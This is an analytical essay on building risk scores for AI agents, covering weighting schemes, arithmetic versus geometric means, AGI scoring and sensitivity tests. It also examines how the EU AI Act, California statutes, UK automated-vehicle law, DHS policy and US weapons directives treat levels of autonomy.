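In the extreme case, an index counts the same thing twice. Suppose it gives equal weight to autonomy, efficacy and tool access, and assessors always give an agent the same level for efficacy and tool access. An agent at (5,2,2) averages 3.0 and one at (2,4,4) averages 3.3. Without tool access, the averages are 3.5 and 3.0, so the order reverses.

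A high correlation doesn't prove double counting, though. The OECD mentions two measures of how ready firms are for e-business, the share that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88, but they arguably measured different things. Capability and autonomy might also rise together because developers give their best models more freedom, and each could still add to the danger separately.

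Changing the weights can't always fix the mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that, because of correlations among the components, often no set of non-negative weights could give the components the importance that developers had stated.

A risk score, however, should not aim to give every dimension equal influence. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one dimension offsets a given amount of the other. If efficacy has a weight of 0.4 and autonomy 0.2, one level of efficacy offsets two levels of autonomy. That ratio should reflect how the dimensions cause harm, which doesn't depend on how much they vary among the agents on the market. If every agent in a firm has an efficacy of 4, efficacy doesn't affect their ranking, but it still adds to each agent's score and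 may put all of them above a legal threshold. Measuring influence is mainly useful for checking claims about an index, such as a vendor's claim that its score treats all dimensions as equally important.

### Where weights come from

| Source | How it works | Main difficulty for an agency index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every dimension counts the same | Splitting a dimension in two doubles its weight |
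| Experts | Each expert divides, say, 100 points among the dimensions | Experts may express importance, while the formula uses their answers as rates of exchange |
| Statistics | A method such as *principal components analysis* derives weights from the correlations in the data | A dimension that doesn't vary with the others gets little weight, however dangerous it is |
| Benefit of the doubt | Each system gets the weights that suit it best | Systems no longer share one formula |

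The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, however they are chosen. This includes equal weights, which can hide the lack of any evidence for a better choice. Asking experts to set weights by dividing points among the indicators makes the judgement explicit, but it puts a serious strain on them when there are more than 10 to 12 indicators.

Statistical weights are based on correlations among agents, which don't measure how much harm each dimension causes, though such weights look more objective. Paruolo and colleagues add that they are hard to interpret and communicate. The builders of one index of product market regulation replaced them with a simpler and more transparent method.

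Benefit-of-the-doubt weights make some sense for countries, which may have different priorities. Each country gets the weights that give it the highest score, so a poor ranking can't be due to somebody else's priorities. The equivalent for a risk score would be to give each system the weights that make it look safest. With all the weight on generality, the power-grid controller (5,5,1,1) would score 1, as low as any system in the example, while the office assistant (3,3,3,3) scores 3 whatever the weights. A regulator could instead give each system the weights that make it look most dangerous. The controller and the adviser would then score 5, the same as taking the maximum of their levels. Requiring a weight of at least 10% for every dimension would still let the controller's score range from 1.8 to 4.2.

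### Dawes's defence of equal weights

Despite these problems, equal weights can work surprisingly well. Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. The predictors were each student's score on a standard admissions exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

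| Method of prediction | Correlation with professors' later ratings |
|---|---|
| Average rating by the admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Weights fitted by regression, tested on other students | 0.38 |
| Equal weights after standardising the predictors | 0.48 |

(The committee's figure covers only 23 of the students, because its rating scale changed from year to year.)

Regression finds the weights that best fit the data, but with few cases these weights partly fit noise. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it does better than equal weights on new cases. For an agency profile with four dimensions, it would need 60 to 80 systems with known outcomes, and for one with twelve dimensions, 180 to 240.

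Dawes argues that the committee did poorly because people are good at choosing and rating the relevant factors but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors rated features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgement didn't predict how long patients survived, but a regression on their ratings of the features did. By analogy, a safety team might do better to rate an agent on each dimension and combine the ratings with a formula than to rely on an overall impression.

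The argument depends on two conditions that agent risk meets only partly. Dawes could compare predictions with an outcome, the professors' ratings. Nobody has a comparable record of harm for a large set of agents, since serious harms are rare and incident reports usually don't show how many similar agents ran without trouble. Dawes also recommends equal weights when there is no measurable outcome, as when a university wants to admit students who will thrive in their careers decades later. The formula may still beat intuition in such cases, but nobody can check whether it does.

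Each predictor must also have a known direction of effect on risk that stays the same whatever the values of the other predictors. Efficacy probably meets this condition, but goal complexity and autonomy may not, because more of either can sometimes lower the risk.

Even where both conditions hold, a good correlation justifies using a score for triage more than it justifies setting a legal threshold. A correlation of 0.48 means the score explains 23% of the variation in outcomes. Reviewing the highest-scoring agents first would still be better than choosing at random, but many agents near a threshold would be on the wrong side of it. A score can also predict ordinary failures well but miss the rare case that does the most damage.

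### The Human Development Index changes its average

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 it was an arithmetic mean of three normalised indicators. It then became a geometric mean. In the notation of Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, slightly simplified, the two formulas are

H_old = (L + S + Y)/3

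H_new = L^(1/3) × S^(1/3) × Y^(1/3).

*What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, defends the change. Under the new formula, a country gains most from improving its weakest dimension, whereas under the old one it gained equally from improving any dimension.

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objects that the new HDI formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones. In Zimbabwe, which had the lowest income of any country in 2010, an extra $0.52 of annual income per person would have raised the HDI more than an extra year of life expectancy. The new formula also valued additional schooling at many times its economic return.

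For example, suppose a country has a longevity indicator of 0.40 and an income indicator of 0.05. Raising income by 0.01 multiplies that indicator by 1.2. The country would have to multiply longevity by 1.2 too, from 0.40 to 0.48, to raise the geometric mean by as much. A gain of 0.01 in income is therefore worth a gain of 0.08 in longevity. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.01 in either indicator has the same value.

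According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the official reports have never explicitly discussed the index's trade-offs. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a critical reply, isolates the effect of the change of formula by keeping the data the same and changing only the average. This substantially lowers the scores of countries with a low HDI, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

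It may be hard for an index to get both its trade-offs and its rankings right. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's proposed alternative to the Human Development Index (HDI) has more sensible trade-offs but produces less sensible rankings. The paper traces each problem to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without those assumptions.

A geometric agency index would have trade-offs as odd as the HDI's. The power-grid controller's geometric mean is 2.24. Reducing its efficacy from 5 to 4 would lower the score by only 0.12. If the operator then let it do a few closely related tasks, raising its generality from 1 to 2, the score would rise to 2.51, higher than before the restriction. An operator trying to lower the score would do better to keep the controller specialised than to limit its power over the grid. Anyone proposing a formula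 should calculate several such trade-offs and check whether they make sense, because the weights alone don't show them.

### Scoring artificial general intelligence

The closest AI equivalent of the HDI is a score for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which draws on over a century of research into how people's results on different tests correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

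| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The table also shows that weight and influence can differ. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed together have 30% of the weight but contribute nothing to the 30-point difference between the two models.

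Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90 points overall but none for storing memories, and this kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They therefore recommend reporting the profile with the score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the weights need to be disclosed, because the theory of human cognition behind the ten abilities doesn't determine them.

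Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with one that penalises imbalance between abilities. Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, so a severe weakness in one limits how well a system can use the others. The method calculates the generalized mean for every exponent from 1 (the arithmetic mean) down to −1 (the harmonic mean, which is stricter than the geometric mean), then averages the results. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point above GPT-5's total in the table.

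These lower scores depend partly on an arbitrary constant. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With the table's scores written as fractions, replacing GPT-5's zero with 0.000001 gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 0.01 gives about 39%. Few tests could distinguish those two levels of ability, but using the larger constant more than doubles the result.

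Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that its score for GPT-5, 24%, is closer than the arithmetic mean, 58%, to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers choose how hard to make it, and an easier one would have matched the arithmetic mean.

Penalising imbalance is reasonable when measuring progress towards AGI, because a system missing any essential ability falls short, but it could understate risk. A model with exceptional hacking ability and no long-term memory would score low on Fourati's measure, even though its lack of memory might do little to make it safer. If a risk index penalises anything, it should be extreme strengths, which requires an exponent above 1.

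### Testing the weights

The OECD recommends testing a composite index by varying every disputable choice, including the indicators, normalisation, weights and formula. To vary the weights, it describes drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each indicator, dividing each by their sum so that the weights add up to 1, and repeating this 10,000 times.

The three invented systems are simple enough to need no simulation. Let s be the combined weight of autonomy and efficacy. The weighted arithmetic means are

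controller: 1 + 4s; assistant: 3; adviser: 5 − 4s.

With equal weights, s is 0.5 and all three systems score 3. If s rises to 0.51, the controller scores 3.04 and comes first. If s falls to 0.49, the adviser comes first. No set of weights can put the assistant alone in first or last place.

In the weighted geometric mean, the weights become exponents. The controller scores 5^s, the adviser 5^(1−s) and the assistant 3. The controller now beats the assistant only if s is above about 0.68. The table below gives the exact chance that each system comes first when the weights follow the OECD's procedure, with and without restrictions on which dimensions weigh most.

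| Formula | Restriction on the weights | Controller first | Assistant first | Adviser first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Arithmetic | Efficacy weighs most | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Arithmetic | Autonomy and efficacy weigh most | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric | None | 12.6% | 74.8% | 12.6% |
| Geometric | Efficacy weighs most | 25.2% | 74.8% | 0% |
| Geometric | Autonomy and efficacy weigh most | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0% |

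The choice of formula therefore matters at least as much as the weights. The assistant usually ranks as the riskiest system under the geometric mean, but varying only the weights in an arithmetic mean would never put it first.

The restrictions are useful because experts may agree on which dimensions matter more without agreeing on exact weights. If they accept the arithmetic mean and agree that autonomy and efficacy matter more than the other two dimensions, that is enough to determine the whole ranking. A regulator could then publish the ranking without defending specific weights.

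These percentages depend on how we draw the weights, so they aren't probabilities that a ranking is correct. Dividing random numbers by their sum tends to produce weights near 25%. If we instead make every combination of weights equally likely, the assistant comes first under the geometric mean in 52% of cases, down from 75%.

A threshold needs its own test because a system's score can cross it without changing the system's rank. If strict duties begin at a score of 2.5, the controller is exempt in 21% of draws under the arithmetic mean and 68% under the geometric mean, while the assistant is covered in every draw under both. A legislator who adopted either formula with that threshold would have to explain why the law could exempt an unsupervised system that can black out a region but would always cover an office assistant.

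## What "varying levels of autonomy" means in law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions levels of autonomy in its definition of an AI system, but these levels mostly don't determine a developer's duties. The Act contains no scale of autonomy, such as the one from A.0 to A.5, and almost any system that uses AI techniques is autonomous enough to meet the definition. The degree of autonomy matters later, and for far fewer systems, when a developer has to decide how people will supervise a product.

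### A low bar for entry

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system by seven elements. The system is machine-based, is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

EU laws open with numbered recitals that explain the articles. Under Recital 12, "varying levels of autonomy" means that a system has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

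The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret the autonomy condition as excluding only systems that people operate manually throughout. If someone types in an input and the system produces an output that nobody controlled or exactly specified, the system has enough independence to qualify. The research adviser (1,1,5,5), which does nothing until someone asks it a question, therefore meets the condition, as does the unsupervised power-grid controller (5,5,1,1). The threshold falls roughly between A.0 and A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and the four higher levels don't affect whether a system meets it.

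A high level of autonomy can't make up for another missing element of the definition. A thermostat may run for years without help, but it follows fixed rules and infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system. The Commission's other examples of software outside the definition include a database filter, a classical chess program and a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. All of them work unaided once started. A grid controller that only followed rules written by engineers would probably be outside the Act too, even if it were dangerous.

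The autonomy condition excludes almost no systems that infer. The Commission regards the capacity to infer as the key to a system's autonomy, and when a system works out its own outputs, nobody has exactly specified them. Deleting the words about autonomy would probably change the Act's scope very little.

Article 3 defines 68 terms, but "level of autonomy" isn't one of them. The Commission's guidelines at one point require "some reasonable degree" of independence, without explaining what "reasonable" adds to the recital. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and considers an exhaustive list of covered systems impossible. Lawyers call this kind of test a *standard* because it relies on the decision-maker's judgment, unlike a *bright-line rule*, which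 depends on a fact fixed in advance, such as a number.

### From the OECD to California

The phrase comes from the AI principles that OECD member countries adopted in 2019. Its wording has changed as other lawmakers have borrowed it, as we can see from the OECD's explanation of its 2023 update and from *AB 2885* (2024), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

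| Text | Wording on autonomy |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology, January 2023 | The same |
| OECD, November 2023 | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | A system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
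| California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill | The same as the EU's |
| California's AB 2885, 2024 | A system "that varies in its level of autonomy" |

The OECD changed its sentence on autonomy in 2023 because readers might have thought it meant that a single system's autonomy changes over time. In both OECD versions, that sentence stands alone and describes AI systems as a group. The EU's legislators kept the older phrase but made it a condition that each system must meet under the AI Act, and a system with a fixed level of autonomy doesn't obviously have "varying levels" of it. Recital 12 resolves this by requiring only some independence.

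California's wording is even easier to misread. AB 2885, which gave the state a general definition of AI, didn't mention autonomy until the committee proposed adding it to match international definitions. Taken literally, the added words require each system's own level of autonomy to vary, which is the reading the OECD wanted to prevent. A company could argue that its agent's autonomy never varies because the agent always asks for approval. That argument would probably fail, since the committee wanted the definition to cover AI at various levels of complexity.

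The committee wanted one broad definition that each bill could then narrow, and did not expect this definition to decide who has duties. In the 2023–24 session, California's legislators had introduced 63 bills and resolutions that mentioned AI, up from 13 in the previous session, and many contained their own definitions.

Later statutes use numbers to limit whom they cover. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a law on catastrophic risks that repeats the words about autonomy. The law applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and many of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1* shows the same definition in a law on generative AI, which covers providers whose systems have over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users.

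SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year how to update the law's limits. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute meets these criteria reasonably well, but a level of autonomy would meet them poorly, partly because a developer or customer can change it after release by adding or removing an approval step.

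SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does take human supervision into account. It includes the risk that a model causes mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But those words describe supervision of particular conduct, so applying them doesn't require rating the model's general level of autonomy.

### Different autonomy, same class

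Under the AI Act, a long list of duties applies to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways for a system to be high-risk:

- The system is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.
- The system's intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

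The intended purpose is the use that the provider (usually the developer) describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The system's autonomy isn't part of either test. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the draft guidelines, because it can't change what the system is for. Three invented agents show the result, assuming none of the Act's exceptions for Annex III applies.

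| Agent | Autonomy | Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applications for a recruiter who reads them all | Low | Recruitment | Yes |
| Rejects job applicants without review | High | Recruitment | Yes |
| Orders a firm's stationery without review | High | Not listed | No |

The providers of both recruitment agents have the same duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that they must manage the product's risks, document it, assess whether it conforms to the Act, attach a CE mark and register it in an EU database.

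An agent's generality can affect its class more than its autonomy does. If a company sells the office assistant (3,3,3,3) for every kind of office work, its intended purpose under the draft guidelines would include high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, especially if these are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service wouldn't change this if the company's advertisements showed the assistant reading CVs.

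Even if the company consistently excluded recruitment, a customer could set up the assistant as an agent for sifting CVs. The customer could then take on a provider's duties, even though it had not developed the underlying technology. The assistant might be equally autonomous in both cases.

### Where the level counts

Once a system is high-risk, its level of autonomy affects what human oversight the law requires. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its outputs and stop it safely.

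For the recruitment agent that only ranks applications, the main danger is that the recruiter accepts the ranking without thinking, so the provider might show the recruiter each application before its score. Nobody sees the other agent's rejections as they happen, so its provider might add an alarm for unusual rejection rates and send a sample of rejections to a person who can reverse them. The same legal duty therefore requires different work from each provider.

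Article 14 also seems to set an upper limit on autonomy, since people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The system can still act alone most of the time. But if the power-grid controller is high-risk and nobody can oversee or control it, its provider could hardly comply. Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a similar view in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The agency calls for a person to be present at some point in the process, and for stricter checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight.

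Article 14(3) gives no weights for its three factors, and they overlap. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and more autonomy can raise the probability by removing the person who would have caught a mistake. A formula that included both risk and autonomy would then count autonomy twice, as Narayanan and Nagaraj's score does. A provider that justifies its measures in words can avoid double counting, but it still has to decide how much oversight is enough.

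It isn't yet clear how to check that decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. The results could differ, since a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button but not that a tired operator would press it in time.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the system's user acts on it, however autonomous the system is. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement or border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

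None of these oversight duties applies yet, although the definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

### No separate category for agents

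The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category under the Act. It considers them covered by the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

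The ordinary rules therefore apply, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, they have also included transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content. The Commission can also consider an agent's autonomy when deciding whether to designate the underlying model as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties.

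The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. It is monitoring developments, and its AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

The draft guidelines on high-risk systems do address the splitting of a high-risk task among several systems, which is especially likely with agents. Mondaq reports that the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, if one agent summarised CVs, a second scored the summaries and a third sent interview invitations, a company couldn't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that no single agent selects candidates.

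The Act also covers some effects of agents on each other. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and oversight of a high-risk system must address the risks of such misuse. For instance, the provider of a purchasing agent in a high-risk setting might have to plan for manipulation by a seller's agent.

### Is the vagueness a defect?

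The law firm Linklaters argues in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that the definition is opaque and that the Commission's guidelines make it worse. It says autonomy has no technical meaning here and seems to come from philosophy rather than computer science. It also calls "varying" levels of autonomy and "may" adapt "vagueness on top of vagueness", because a reader can't tell how much autonomy or adaptiveness the law requires.

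Linklaters finds the Commission's contrast with manual control equally unhelpful, since most programs run by themselves once written. Microsoft doesn't have to intervene while a customer types in Word, for example. This is a fair criticism of using the autonomy condition to distinguish AI from other software, but it weakens the whole definition less, because the inference condition is meant to exclude ordinary software.

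The inference condition also has problems. The Commission excludes a program that uses machine learning to predict satellite traffic and allocate bandwidth, but includes one that estimates energy consumption from smart meters and weather forecasts, although both find patterns in data to make predictions. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a program falls outside the definition, a test Linklaters considers unprincipled.

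The main reason not to worry about the definition, also from Linklaters, is that most of the Act's duties fall on a few narrow categories. Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep". Sophisticated products in those categories will usually be AI systems on any reading of the definition, and outside them it makes little practical difference whether a product counts as one. The Commission likewise expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act.

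That defence is weaker where a simple method does a high-risk job. A bank might score loan applicants with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that the Commission mentions in its exclusion for mathematical optimisation. The bank could argue that its program isn't an AI system, while a competitor using a neural network for the same decisions would have to meet all the high-risk duties. The dispute would be about inference, since the two programs could be equally autonomous.

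A low, flexible condition for autonomy seems like good drafting. The Act's legislators wanted a definition that could accommodate rapid technical change, and they could narrow its effects in later provisions. A minimum of A.3 would have exempted the agent that only ranks job applications, even though a careless recruiter could let it decide who gets an interview. That minimum would also have let a provider take the other recruitment agent out of the Act's scope by adding an approval button that recruiters press without reading.

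The argument for flexibility is weaker for Article 14(3), where the same undefined term affects what a provider has to build. Technical standards may help, because a provider that follows a standard officially adopted for the Act is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. AESIA reported in December 2025 that a standard covering human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development. If the final standard doesn't explain how oversight should change with autonomy, each provider will have to decide that itself and defend its decision to the authorities.

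## Laws that draw a line on autonomy

The AI Act mostly does without a threshold for autonomy, because its definition covers almost any system that infers and its stricter duties depend on how a system is used. Rules on self-driving cars, automated decisions and weapons need a threshold because they treat a machine that acts alone differently from one that a person operates.

### Rules, standards and their costs

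A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright-line rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards.

This timing affects who does the work. Lawmakers who write a rule must study the problem and fix the details in advance, so rules usually take more work to write. A standard leaves that work to every firm deciding how to act and every official who later judges the firm, so standards usually take more work to apply. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often people will use the law.

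Suppose a regulator could spend £2 million writing a precise rule about autonomy or £200,000 writing a standard. Checking a product against the rule costs a firm £1,000, while legal advice about the standard costs £10,000. The rule costs £1.8 million more to write but saves £9,000 per product, so it is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 200 products. If the regulator has to rewrite the rule every year at the same cost because of new technology, the rule must apply to more than 200 products a year to remain cheaper.

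Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A firm that can't afford advice on a standard may simply guess.

Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set, which weakens the common objection that rules cover harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A table that assigned a risk class to each of the 1,296 possible agency profiles would be a very detailed rule. A single cut-off on autonomy misclassifies many more systems than such a table would, because it ignores the rest of the profile.

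### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 systems, 25 of which are dangerous enough to need strict duties. The regulator knows each system's autonomy level but not which systems are dangerous.

| Autonomy level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 10 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Dangerous systems | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If strict duties start at level 4, they apply to 25 systems, of which 15 are dangerous and 10 are harmless. The other 10 dangerous systems fall below level 4, so the duties don't apply to them. The next table gives the errors for each cut-off and their weighted total, counting each harmless system covered as 1 and each dangerous system missed as 1, 4 or 10.

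| Duties start at | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems burdened | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Cost if a miss counts 4 | Cost if a miss counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Level 2 | 1 | 46 | 47 | 50 | **56** |
| Level 3 | 4 | 24 | 28 | **40** | 64 |
| Level 4 | 10 | 10 | **20** | 50 | 110 |
| Level 5 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 75 | 183 |

The best cut-off falls from level 4 to level 3 and then to level 2 as misses become more costly. We can find it without calculating the totals. If a miss costs r times as much as an unnecessary burden, and p is the share of systems at a level that are dangerous, covering that level is worthwhile when

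p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r).

When r is 4, the required share is 20%, so the duties should apply at level 3, where 30% of the systems are dangerous, but not at level 2, where 12% are. This method gives a single cut-off only because the dangerous share rises with every level. If level 2 were more dangerous than level 3, perhaps because supervisors paid more attention at level 3, no single cut-off would be right.

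Every cut-off in the example produces at least 20 errors. A standard could do better because the decision-maker can consider more than autonomy, but only if that person judges well. If r is 4 and decision-makers misjudge the same share of dangerous systems as of harmless ones, the standard beats the best cut-off when that share is below about 23%. The regulator would also have to pay for 100 individual judgments.

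### Self-driving cars

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5 on a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted. Its *Automated Driving* (2014) puts the key distinction between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the human driver still performs part of the driving task, such as watching the road, while at level 3 the system performs all of it. A level 2 car might steer and brake by itself for an hour, so a passenger could easily mistake it for a level 3 car.

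Legislators can use the levels of driving automation, but the levels don't contain legal duties. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists answering questions of scope in developing laws among its purposes. Yet its first guiding principle is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and the 2014 summary calls the levels "technical rather than legal". These positions are consistent if lawmakers use a level to specify which cars a law covers and justify the duties on other grounds.

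A car's automation level identifies who is driving but doesn't measure how well. SAE International notes that cars at any level may have features that intervene to avoid a crash, so a car at a low level may still have automatic emergency braking. A statute that treated level 4 as safer or more dangerous than level 2 would rest on a claim that the scale doesn't support.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets its own test for self-driving without using a level number. A vehicle satisfies the test if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using one of its features, and it can do so "safely and legally". The assessment depends on the location and circumstances of the intended travel, so a car might pass for motorways in dry weather but fail for country lanes in snow.

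The question of safety arises only if a vehicle passes the autonomy part of the test, and the safety part is a standard. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles when assessing a vehicle. Those principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Ministers can thus raise or lower their safety expectations for a car's driving without changing what counts as autonomous.

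The Act handles further degrees of autonomy with two categories. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *Why is the AV Act important?*, explains that some authorised vehicles will have a "user in charge", who can take over if necessary, and others will have none. In both cases a company answers to regulators for the automated driving and may face sanctions if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction.

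Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the official online text marks the part containing the test as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. Ministers must also set many of the details in secondary legislation.

### Decisions based "solely" on AI

Some rules apply to individual decisions instead of products. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) prohibits relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties and denials of government benefits. DHS kept this ban when it revised its AI policy in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

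The revised policy also has a second, lower line. It requires human oversight of "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, for example on someone's civil rights or access to public services. Three ways of handling a benefits claim show how the two lines work together:

- An AI system rejects the claim and nobody looks at it. The output is the sole basis for the denial, so the ban applies.
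- An officer reads the file and rejects the claim mainly because an AI system scored it as probable fraud. The ban doesn't apply, but the oversight requirement does.
- An AI system translates the applicant's letter and an officer decides. DHS has clarified that support functions such as translation don't make AI the sole basis for a decision.

The case is harder when an officer confirms every rejection without reading the file. An officer who handles 400 claims in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, on average. A literal reading of "solely" might exclude these decisions, because a person took part in all of them.

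UK data protection law handles this case with a standard. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no *meaningful* human involvement, so a nominal reviewer doesn't change its status. This standard has the drawback Kaplow describes, because every organisation has to work out what "meaningful" requires. That helps explain the inconsistent practice the UK regulator found.

Because the line applies to each decision, the same software can fall on either side of it from one claim to the next, depending on what the officer does. This suits the applicant, who cares about how the department handled the claim rather than how it designed the software. But an inspector can't tell which side a decision falls on by examining the software. They would need records of what the officer saw, how long the officer took and how often officers overruled the system. Even then, a low rate of overruling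 could mean that officers are careless or that the system is usually right.

A legal threshold that applies only to the final decision also leaves out earlier steps. Suppose an AI system picks 500 of 10,000 claims for investigation, and an officer carefully decides each of the 500. No denial relies solely on AI, but the system has determined which claimants were at risk of denial.

Under the revised policy, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including its bans on certain uses, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer must coordinate with other officials and document the reasons.

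### Weapons that select their own targets

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the American military's policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further human input. A semi-autonomous system can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

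The line therefore depends on autonomy in one function, selecting targets. A missile can fly, navigate and chase a moving vehicle by itself and still be semi-autonomous if a person chose the vehicle. This also means the category can include weapons older than modern AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, says the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition. Harpy's very low generality doesn't affect whether it qualifies.

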